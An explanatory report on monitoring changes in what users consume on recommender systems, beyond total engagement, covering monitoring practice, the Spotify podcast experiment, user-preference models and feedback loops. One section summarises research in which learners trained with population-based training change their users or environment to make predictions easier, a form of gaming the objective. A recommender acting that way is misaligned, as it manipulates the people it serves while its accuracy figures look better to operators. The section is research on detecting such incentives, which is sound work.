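# Detecting drift in what people consume on recommender systems, beyond total engagement

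## What a recommender is and what its monitors watch

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a service shows each user. Recommenders fill video feeds, music playlists, the product rows of online shops and the timelines of social networks. The companies that run them judge them mostly by how often people click, how long they watch and whether they come back. These figures measure how much people consume but not what they consume. Viewers can spend the same two hours a day on a feed while their viewing narrows to a single topic, or while millions of them converge on the same few hundred videos. Operators need other measurements to detect such changes, and most monitoring systems do not collect them.

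### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

A recommender starts from a log of what each user saw and did, such as which videos they finished, skipped or shared, and which products they put in the basket. Engineers use this log to train a model that predicts how a given user will respond to a given item. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) divides the work that follows into three steps. Candidate generation makes a deliberately broad selection from the catalogue, using little computation. Ranking then gives each candidate a score, usually a prediction of engagement, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep it varied. "Engagement" is the industry's word for clicks, shares, viewing time and similar reactions. Operators take these as signs that an item has value to the user, though they never measure that value exactly.

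X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, so outsiders can see how it ranks posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. Each time a user opens the timeline, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool, and a larger neural network then estimates the probability that the user will reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it, watch its video or react negatively to it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. X released a new version in January 2026 that uses a different prediction model but combines the probabilities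 in the same way. In the weights it published that August, a reply had fallen to 5.0. Unlike the probabilities, the weights are set by the company according to which reactions it wants, and changing them can alter what millions of people see overnight.

The user scrolls, reacting to some posts and ignoring others. The service logs those reactions and trains the next model on them, a cycle known as the feedback loop. Most large services run more than one such model. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports more than a thousand on Instagram alone, which rank comments and notifications as well as posts and videos.

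### Exposure, consumption and outcome metrics

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user is shown about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours in the app.

The 400 videos are the user's exposure, which is everything the service showed, whether or not the user took any interest. The 120 are the user's consumption, which is what the user watched or, on other services, played, read or bought. The 1.8 hours are an outcome metric, a measure of a result the operator wants. Total engagement is the sum or average of such hours over all users. Luo and colleagues call aggregate engagement the platform's central business metric because the platform's income from advertising, gifts to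 live-streamers and sales commissions depends on it.

The line between exposure and consumption depends partly on convention. Under a ten-second rule, fewer than 120 videos would count as watched, and more short clips than long ones would be excluded. The line also depends on the interface. In a full-screen feed that plays automatically, the user at least briefly considers every video, whereas a shopper can overlook a row of suggested products. Luo and colleagues therefore record each video category's share of what the platform recommended and its share of what the user played. If cooking makes up 40 of the 400 videos shown and 30 of the 120 watched, it accounts for 10 percent of exposure and 25 percent of consumption, and neither figure can be calculated from the 1.8 hours.

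*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) used logs from a news service to score how evenly articles were spread over categories, with higher scores for a more even spread. Recommended articles scored 0.84 and clicked articles scored 0.54. Part of that gap is an artefact of counting, since a reader who clicks five times cannot cover as many categories as a list of a hundred recommendations. To correct for this, the study repeatedly drew a random sample of each reader's recommendations, equal in size to the reader's number of clicks. Clicks were still more concentrated, with the largest category's share about 7 percentage points higher among clicks than among the sampled recommendations. An operator who checked only the variety of recommendations would have overestimated the variety of what people read.

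### What counts as drift

Drift, as used here, is a lasting change in a distribution relative to a stated reference period. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) found that every feature in data from a large commercial recommender fluctuated over time, though for most users and items the fluctuations stayed within bounds. A monitor that treated every fluctuation as drift would raise alarms constantly, so the definition covers only lasting changes. The reference period matters because viewing in December may look unusual compared with November but ordinary compared with the previous December.

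Machine-learning engineers use the word "drift" mainly for changes that can make a model's predictions less accurate. One is a change in the data that go into the model, called its inputs. Another is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same user and the same item now lead to a different response. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives an example from news, where the inputs drift if the available articles change while readers' interests stay the same, and the relation drifts if readers' interests change while the articles stay the same. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), engineers can detect a change in inputs from the inputs alone, but detecting a change in the relation typically also requires recorded outcomes. The first kind is usually called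 "data drift" and the second "concept drift", though according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024) the literature often swaps the two names.

A change in what users consume is a separate kind of drift. Suppose that cooking rises from 10 to 40 percent of viewing over three months. Cooks may have uploaded more videos, or viewers may have developed a taste for them. Or the company may only have raised the weight on a reaction that cooking videos happen to attract. In that last case, the catalogue and the viewers' tastes have not changed, and the model may predict as well as before, but people watch something different. Detecting this drift requires information about each item's subject, which a model often doesn't need in order to predict clicks.

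### What production monitors check

The oldest checks treat a recommender like any other web service and measure whether it responds and how quickly. *Measuring operational quality of recommendations* (2018), a talk from the fashion retailer Zalando, pointed out that a service can pass both checks while its recommendations get worse. For example, if personalisation fails, the system may fall back on a list of popular items, and the monitor still records a fast, successful response. Meta (2024) makes the same point about its advertising models, which should count as unreliable if they are always available but consistently wrong.

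Engineers therefore also monitor the model's inputs. Outbrain, a company that places recommended articles and advertisements on publishers' websites, built a system called Drifter for this purpose, which Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues (2023), in *Drifter*, describe. Outbrain's models predict clicks and purchases from hundreds of features, a feature being one piece of information about the user, the item or the page. They update every few minutes or even faster, so a fault in the data does damage quickly. Drifter reads batches of the same data that the models receive and computes several figures for each feature:

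- its coverage, or how often the feature has a value at all
- its cardinality, the number of different values it takes
- its change over a time window that each team sets for itself
- its rank, an estimate of how much the feature contributes to predicting the outcome.

The figures go to a dashboard, and an alert follows when one of them changes by more than a preset threshold. Škrlj and colleagues found that simple differences between two points in time were enough to understand a problem, though more elaborate methods were available. In one case, the system detected that a feature several teams had worked to introduce had gone missing for a while. The feature's coverage and rank fell and then recovered, but its variability stayed different from before, a sign that the process producing it had also changed. Each copy of Drifter needs less than a gigabyte of memory, and Outbrain uses it on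 a platform that makes up to a billion predictions per second.

Drifter might detect that users had begun to watch one topic and little else if one of the features it monitors happened to summarise each user's recent topics. The alert would then report an unusual change in a column of data, and an engineer looking for a broken pipeline would find none and could reasonably close the case. If no feature contained topic information, the change might not trigger any alert.

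The next checks cover the model's predictions. Instagram's engineers combine two measures, calibration and normalized entropy, into a signal they call model stability. Calibration is the ratio of predicted clicks to actual clicks and should stay near 1. Normalized entropy measures how well the model separates the items a user will act on from the rest. Meta illustrates the need for such a signal with a golf fan who has no interest in cooking but receives cooking videos. Accuracy measures detect that error, but they don't flag a golf fan who used to watch golf, comedy and travel and now gets only golf, because the predictions for that user may be excellent.

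The last group of monitors tracks outcome metrics: clicks, viewing time, purchases and retention, the share of users who return. These metrics carry great weight in decisions. Meta's engineers remark that a 1 percent gain in time spent on the app might justify doubling a model's computing costs. But Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), who work on recommenders at Netflix, point out in *Beyond Raw Engagement* that a click count reflects both a title's quality and the position the model gave it, so developers who have only aggregate counts must guess why performance dropped. They instead estimate how much engagement the service would lose if it removed a title and the recommender put the next-best one in its place. When this estimate suddenly dipped for one title but held steady for similar ones, the team traced the dip to wrongly assigned outcomes in the training data. *MOSS* (2026), which uses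 language-model judges to check a shop's product recommendations, notes that totals can also hide a fault that affects few items. Both systems detect faults in the service that totals can miss, but neither is built to follow the mix of things a person consumes.

The gap appears to be general. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted the properties they monitor into 15 groups. The most common were service performance, changes in inputs, safety and changes in predictions. None of the 15 groups covers the variety or concentration of what users consume. The nearest, "business and application impact", covers downstream results such as conversions. Few of the sources deal with recommendation and many are vendors' websites, so large platforms may still track consumption internally. Some services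 do measure it. For example, the news organisation in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) calculates how evenly impressions and clicks are each spread across the sections of its site, because variety is one of its journalistic aims.

### The stages of a consumption monitor

Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as a sequence of steps: define what to watch, observe it, detect problems, notify someone, analyse the cause and respond. Monitoring consumption involves much the same steps, plus one to establish what the items are.

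1. Log: the service records every item it showed and every item the user consumed, with the time and the route by which the user reached it.
2. Label: people or software assign each item a topic, a creator or another category.
3. Measure: the monitor turns the labelled records into figures for variety, concentration or repetition.
4. Compare: it sets those figures against a reference, such as an earlier period or a group of users on an older recommender.
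5. Alert: it notifies a responsible team when a difference is larger and more persistent than ordinary fluctuation.
6. Find the cause: analysts work out whether the change came from the recommender, the catalogue, the season or the users themselves.
7. Respond: the operator corrects the ranking, offers users more control or decides that the change needs no correction.

In the systems that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software handles detection and alerts largely on its own, while people still do much of the setup and most of the investigation. Labelling needs particular scrutiny, because a new classifier that splits "sport" into "football", "tennis" and "cycling" makes measured variety jump on the day of the update even though viewing hasn't changed.

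### Three levels at which consumption can change

Consumption can change within a user, across the catalogue and between users. Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is within a period. Catalogue concentration is how much of all users' total consumption goes to a few items. Between-user difference is how much users' consumption patterns differ.

The three can move in different directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a study of podcast listening on Spotify, describes four hypothetical users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each user's consumption is now more varied, but the group consumes only two items instead of four, and its members no longer differ from one another.

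In the opposite case, four users each divide their time equally among cooking, football, music and news, and then each settles on a different one of the four. Each user now watches only one topic, and no two users watch the same one. Each topic's share of total viewing is still a quarter, so the catalogue-wide distribution hasn't changed. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) therefore defines the breadth of a typical user's consumption and the spread between users as separate quantities.

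Such splits also appear in field data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports a case in which two versions of collaborative filtering, a method that recommends what people with similar histories chose, made individual customers' purchases more varied but total sales less varied. A simpler recommender that showed recently viewed products also made total sales less varied, but didn't change the variety of individual customers' purchases. A shop that measured only individual variety would have missed the fall in total variety in both cases.

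## Why total engagement can rise while consumption gets worse

Total engagement is calculated by adding up each user's minutes, which discards what the user watched, and then adding up the users, which discards the differences between them. If a viewer replaces half an hour of comedy with half an hour of gambling videos, the viewer's total and the overall total both stay the same. The operator can recover some of this information by breaking the total down by topic, but each topic's total is still a sum over users and can hide a large change in a small group.

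### Small groups and departing users

Suppose every user of a video service spends 5 percent of their viewing time on a sensitive topic, such as extreme dieting. The share then rises to 50 percent for one user in twenty and stays at 5 percent for everyone else. If all users watch for equally long, the topic's share of total viewing becomes 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.25 percent. On a service with a million users, 50,000 people now spend half their viewing time on the topic, but its share of total viewing has risen by only 2.25 percentage points.

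That figure would be the same if every user had gone from 5 to 7.25 percent, a change few of them would notice. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to look at the distribution across users, for instance by counting those who spend more than 40 percent of their time on the topic. The count is 50,000 in the first case and zero in the second. Total engagement can stay the same in both cases, because nobody has to watch for longer.

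Total engagement can also rise while users leave. If 100 users each watch for 60 minutes a day, the total is 6,000 minutes. If ten of them quit and the other 90 increase their viewing to 67 minutes, the total rises to 6,030 and the average per remaining user rises by almost 12 percent. A count of active users would show the loss, unless ten new people had signed up in the meantime. In that case the operator would have to follow the original 100 users to see it.

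### The Spotify podcast experiment

New users can distort an average as much as departing ones. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a randomised experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. The experiment ran for two weeks from 18 April 2019. All the users saw a shelf of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the 447,536 users in the control group, Spotify filled the shelf with the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age bracket and country. For the 405,401 in the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the test, and the shelf disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast.

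Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 percent. This was a clear success by the usual standard, and Spotify gave all its users the personalised shelf later that May.

The study also measured the variety of each person's listening across 13 podcast categories, using entropy, a score that is zero when all of a person's listening falls into one category and rises as it spreads more evenly over several. Among users who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51 percent lower in the treatment group. A separate measure of how much listeners' category mixes differed from one another was 5.96 percent higher. On average, listeners in the treatment group therefore heard a narrower range of categories and had less in common with each other. Streams were also less concentrated across the catalogue, with a larger share going to less popular podcasts.

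The 28.90 percent rise in streams came entirely from people who would otherwise not have listened to a podcast. The share of users who streamed at least one rose by 36.33 percent, from 4.8 percent of the control group to about 6.5 percent of the treatment group. The number of listeners grew faster than the number of streams, so the average number of streams per listener fell. The study estimates that personalisation led people who would have listened in either group to stream an average of 0.082 fewer podcasts each, compared with an average of about 1.6 per listener in the control group. An operator who saw only the rise in total streams could easily have concluded that personalisation made podcast listeners listen more.

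The entropy result depends heavily on whom the average includes. Across all users in the experiment, including those who didn't listen, average entropy rose by 21.16 percent because the study scores a person who streams nothing as zero, so anyone who starts listening can only raise the average. For example, if five of 100 users listen with an entropy of 0.62 each, the average over all 100 is 0.031. If seven users then listen with an entropy of 0.55 each, the average rises by about a quarter, to 0.0385, even though every listener has a narrower range than the listeners had before.

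Leaving out the non-listeners solves this problem, but the two groups being compared are then no longer alike. Random assignment made them alike at the start, but the personalised shelf then attracted some listeners whom the popular podcasts would not have. If those people tend to try a single podcast and stop, they lower the average entropy of listeners in the treatment group even if personalisation has not changed what anyone else hears. The difference of 11.51 percent therefore does not estimate the effect on any particular person.

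To get closer to such an effect, the study considered "always takers", people who would have streamed a podcast whichever shelf they saw. It treats every listener in the control group as an always taker, on the assumption that personalisation put nobody off podcasts. In the treatment group, always takers are mixed with people who listened only because of the personalised shelf. The study used age, gender and the age of the account to estimate how likely each listener was to be an always taker, and weighted the listeners accordingly. On this estimate, personalisation lowered the entropy of always takers by 11.29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.00 to 12.26 percent. (A table in an early version of the study prints the difference among listeners with the opposite sign, but the text of that version and the table in the later one both give a decrease.)

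The estimate depends on the assumption that always takers and newcomers of the same age, gender and account age would listen alike. This may not hold, because people who would have found podcasts anyway may well be keener on them than people drawn in by a shelf. The categories are also a rough measure of variety. Podcast makers choose their own category tags, and the researchers divide each stream evenly among them, so someone who plays one podcast with two tags scores higher than someone who plays one podcast with one tag. With so few streams per listener, part of the fall may reflect podcasts with fewer tags. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how large that part is.

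Some of the change also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter. Streams that users started from search or their own library rose by 10.47 percent, and the entropy of these streams was 3.31 percent lower. This suggests that the shelf influenced what people later looked for, although the entropy comparison again covers only people who made such streams. Most of the differences between the two groups shrank quickly after the test ended, when Spotify removed the shelf for a time and then gave both groups the same one. The fading shows what happens when personalisation stops after two weeks, but it does not show what years of personalisation would do.

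### Impulse and considered preference

The discussion so far has counted every minute equally, whatever the user thought of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when people consume things they would rather not. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The host means well but wrongly concludes from the guest's behaviour that they want more.

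Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self and a considered self, going through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that alternative.

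A session then has two phases. In the first, the considered self is still interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of the session is the sum of the two:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user gains v − W from each item in the first phase and loses W on each item in the second, so the expected net benefit is:

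S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if S is not negative. The table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, with only the moreishness changing.

| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wanted | Items consumed on impulse | Session length (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
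| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions lengthen from five items to nine while the benefit to the user falls from 5 to 1. Slightly beyond that point, the user quits and engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the operator can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net benefit.

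Sessions can also lengthen because consumption has improved. If better content kept the considered self interested for nine items instead of five, with no impulsive viewing, sessions would also last nine items, but the benefit would be 9. An operator who records only session length would see the same increase in both cases.

The two causes can also occur together. Celebrity gossip might be both more moreish and more enjoyable than what it replaces, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. Sessions may also lengthen because the content takes longer to give people what they came for, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The operator can't tell from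 session length whether a given feed meets those conditions.

In the model, a service can also lose users while its remaining users watch more. People differ in W, since some have better things to do than others. As the content becomes more moreish, those with the best alternatives stop coming, and the rest stay longer each time. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people choose to use the service as well as how long their sessions last. They also suggest prompting users to take a break. If many leave as soon as they see the prompt, they were probably no longer watching by choice.

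This shows what can happen, but not how often. The people in the model can predict how much a visit will benefit them, and they don't form habits. Real users may misjudge the benefit, or keep returning out of habit after it is gone.

Users can also be worse off when they don't behave impulsively. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who pick the best item on offer or go elsewhere. Most prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the service doesn't know at first which users prefer which. In this model, ranking by engagement can greatly reduce the value users get. A service that starts by showing everyone a mixture can learn their tastes from their choices, with little loss of engagement in the short run.

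### What people say they want to see

Testing whether real feeds have this problem requires a measure of considered preference, and the simplest is to ask people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

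Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the answers varied in the chronological list. Participants liked the engagement-based selection very slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. An operator who saw only the overall average would have concluded that the ranking was giving people what they wanted, even though it was doing the opposite for political tweets.

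The tweets chosen for engagement also expressed more anger (0.47 SD, and 0.75 SD among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading these tweets, participants felt worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). They felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, so the tweets stirred stronger emotions in general, not only unpleasant ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the service with engagement-based ranking than with the chronological timeline.

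Chronological order is a useful comparison because it reflects whom people chose to follow, but it isn't neutral. Past recommendations influenced whom they followed, and authors may have learned to write what the ranking promotes. Participants also had to rate every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The study therefore measures what the ranking exposed people to at one moment, and provides little evidence about what they would have consumed over months. It is also unclear whether the effects on attitudes last. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on political hostility.

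Ranking by what people say they want can also make a feed less varied. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by stated preference. The top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because tweets from the participant's political opponents had dropped out. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. This possible loss of variety is one reason to measure variety separately from satisfaction.

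More recent work on the same platform suggests how the gap between behaviour and preference arises. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring or independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that expressed the values they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. But when X ranked those accounts' posts, it tended to favour the ones that expressed other values, with a correlation of −0.15.

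The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. X's ranking weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so people who replied to posts they disagreed with would have been shown more of them. This explanation rests on only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the study did not test it experimentally.

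### Whether retention would reveal the problem

People who have worked at large platforms have a serious answer to these worries, which is that companies want users to come back for years, and extra time today is worth little if it drives them away later. A group with long experience of working in and studying such companies argues in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, that firms that want their platforms to last have to look beyond engagement. On this view, if a change in consumption really harmed users, they would eventually leave, and a company that tracked retention would find out.

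Some evidence suggests that ranking by engagement does not generally drive people away. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had kept a holdout group of users on a mostly chronological feed for comparison. Those users came back less often and spent less time on the service, and the differences persisted for months or years. In 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

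But they compare entire systems, and the standard feeds also contained rules to demote clickbait and other poor content. The feeds' success therefore does not show that optimizing more strongly for engagement would increase retention further. Two cases from Cunningham and colleagues, based on internal documents and books, deal directly with such rules.

Facebook removed many of its quality rules for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

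In both cases, users' long-run behaviour eventually favoured the higher-quality content, as the objection predicts. But companies often decide on early figures, which in these cases favoured the lower-quality content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that determine whether a feature launches typically last one to two weeks. At Facebook, such a test would probably have favoured removing the quality rules, and at YouTube it would have counted against demoting the tabloid videos. Cunningham adds in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, even where their company cares most about retention.

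Waiting longer helps only if the operator can still tell what caused the result. A large service changes its ranking many times over two years, and without a holdout, no users remain on the old version for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues describe estimating how each ranking weight affects long-term retention as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can test only a few settings. Ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with unrecorded differences between users.

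Retention is also an average over users, so it can hide a change in a small group just as total engagement does. Suppose 2 percent of users leave each month, and the rate doubles to 4 percent among the one in twenty users whose viewing has shifted to a sensitive topic. The overall rate rises from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, which an operator could easily attribute to seasonal variation.

Even a perfectly measured retention rate would miss harm that does not make people leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user keeps coming back while the net benefit falls from 5 to 1, and retention changes only when the net benefit drops below zero. Someone whose feed makes them think worse of their political opponents may not want to leave. General surveys do not easily fill this gap. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a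 typical experiment to detect. Questions about particular posts are more informative, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them.

The objection is therefore strongest for a decline that affects many users and bothers them enough to leave, provided the company keeps a holdout long enough to see it. For smaller groups, or for people who stay, the company has to look at what people consume. Those data also reveal a change sooner, since it appears in the logs the day it happens. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* cites earlier research finding that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave. If that link is causal, a fall in variety might give early warning of departures.

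## How the feedback loop changes what people consume

Because of the feedback loop, the records that train a recommender reflect both what people like and what earlier versions of the system happened to show them. A small accident in what the system shows can therefore become a lasting pattern. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), calls this problem algorithmic confounding.

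### How a small lead grows

Suppose a video service receives two new cooking videos, A and B, that people like equally. Anyone who sees either one has a 10 percent chance of playing it. In the first week the service shows each video 1,000 times, and by luck A gets 105 plays and B gets 95. The service then retrains its model, which ranks the two by total plays so far and gives the leader 70 percent of the 2,000 showings each week. The table shows what happens next, using expected plays for weeks 2 and 3.

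| Week | Times shown (A / B) | Plays that week (A / B) | Plays so far (A / B) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 105 / 95 | 105 / 95 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,400 / 600 | 140 / 60 | 245 / 155 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,400 / 600 | 140 / 60 | 385 / 215 | 170 |

A's chance lead of 10 plays has grown to 170, and each retraining seems to confirm that A is the better video. With slightly different luck in the first week, B would have had the same lead. Total plays stay at 200 a week, so total engagement doesn't show this shift. A's share of weekly plays rises from 52.5 to 70 percent and stays there, because the ranking rule never gives the leader more than 70 percent of the places.

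The model goes wrong by counting plays without adjusting for how often it showed each item. After three weeks, people have played A 10.1 percent of the times they saw it and B 9.8 percent. A model that compared these rates would find almost no difference. Real recommenders usually do predict such rates, but their estimates are less reliable for items they seldom show because they have less data on them.

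The ranking rule affects how quickly a post's early lead becomes permanent. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulates posts that circulate for 72 hours on a social network. When the simulated service ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between early reactions and later visibility reached 0.98 by the tenth time step. By the twentieth it was close to 1, so a post's visibility was essentially settled in the first third of the 72 hours. The correlation was about 0.5 when the service ranked by popularity but drew its candidates from accounts the user followed. Under collaborative filtering, early reactions did not predict later visibility.

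### Selection, popularity and changed tastes

In the cooking example, B loses viewers although nobody's taste has changed. This is popularity reinforcement, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that such bias can arise even if preferences never change. Two other effects can produce similar patterns in the logs.

One way the feedback loop changes what people consume is selection, in which the recommender learns what a user already likes and shows more of it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used test accounts with assigned interests. Only about 10 to 20 percent of the videos fell outside those interests, except during two phases when TikTok tried out other material. The accounts had no tastes of their own, so the narrowness must have come from TikTok's choice of videos. But TikTok did not favour every interest equally.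 When accounts had both neutral interests and an interest in a polarising topic that attracts misinformation, such as vaccines or climate change, their feeds moved towards the neutral videos.

The third effect is a change in users' own preferences, as when someone who sees many cooking videos comes to enjoy cooking. In principle, researchers can distinguish this from selection and popularity reinforcement by changing the recommender. Those two effects work through what the service shows, so their direct effects should fade when it shows something else, whereas a new taste should persist and appear in the user's searches. In the Spotify podcast experiment, most differences between the groups shrank soon after the personalised shelf disappeared, which suggests that the shelf had mainly changed what users were shown. Tastes also change without any recommender, so a lasting change does not prove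 that the recommender caused it.

Simulations and theoretical models can show what follows if tastes change in an assumed way, but they can't settle whether recommenders change tastes, because researchers have to decide in advance how people respond. In *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for such simulations, a list of numbers represents each user's tastes, and an optional setting moves those numbers towards the item the user has just chosen. A theory published by Facebook (2021) assumes that users are slightly inclined to reinforce their own opinions and describes when a recommender would amplify that tendency.

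### The incentive to change users

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict people better or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own predictions or behaviour. The change may affect who uses the service or what each user wants. For example, a news outlet that promotes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. If the resulting audience is easier to predict, accuracy rises even though the model has learned nothing new about its users.

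Such a shift can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, which is its purpose. The shift is a problem when the system ends up with different users, but its designers only wanted it to predict existing users better.

A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden if the algorithm learns as though it were absent. For example, a recommender that learns only from the immediate response to each item cannot learn that today's recommendation makes next month's clicks more predictable. But the incentive still exists, and changing the training method can expose it even if the scoring stays the same.

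To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", small artificial problems that each have an intended solution and a hidden alternative. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner fails the test if it guesses less accurately now to make later predictions easier.

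The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, with the learner playing against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up immediate reward to improve its future conditions.

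Ordinary algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. Their method, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often failed, especially when replacements were frequent. Learners that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves, so they scored well and the outer process copied them.

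Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without meta-learning. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so it credited its current move with rewards that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and users visit more often the better the top article suits them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. An operator watching only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The extra drift appeared only in models with more than 60 percent accuracy, and less accurate models caused less drift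 with population-based training than without it.

A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made. It reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both unit tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

These experiments involve no real people, and the news recommender changes its users by design. They show that the choice of training method can matter as much as the choice of score, but not that any deployed service behaves this way. Still, companies run their own outer process when they test several rankings and keep the one with the best figures. Longer tests can catch harms that short ones miss, as the Facebook and YouTube cases suggest, but if the unit tests are a guide, longer tests could also favour a ranking that gets good figures by changing its users.

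### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulate the feedback loop using real purchase and listening records. Their Amazon data cover 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and their Last.fm data cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. They train eight recommenders on the first months of each dataset, then simulate 24 more months, retraining the recommender after each one. They run every combination five times.

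Each simulated person makes as many choices a day as the real one did, so the recommender cannot change total consumption. The adoption rate is the probability that a choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items, and the researchers set it at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. When a choice does not come from that list, the person picks from a set made up of 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent items from the person's own history and 20 percent unfamiliar items.

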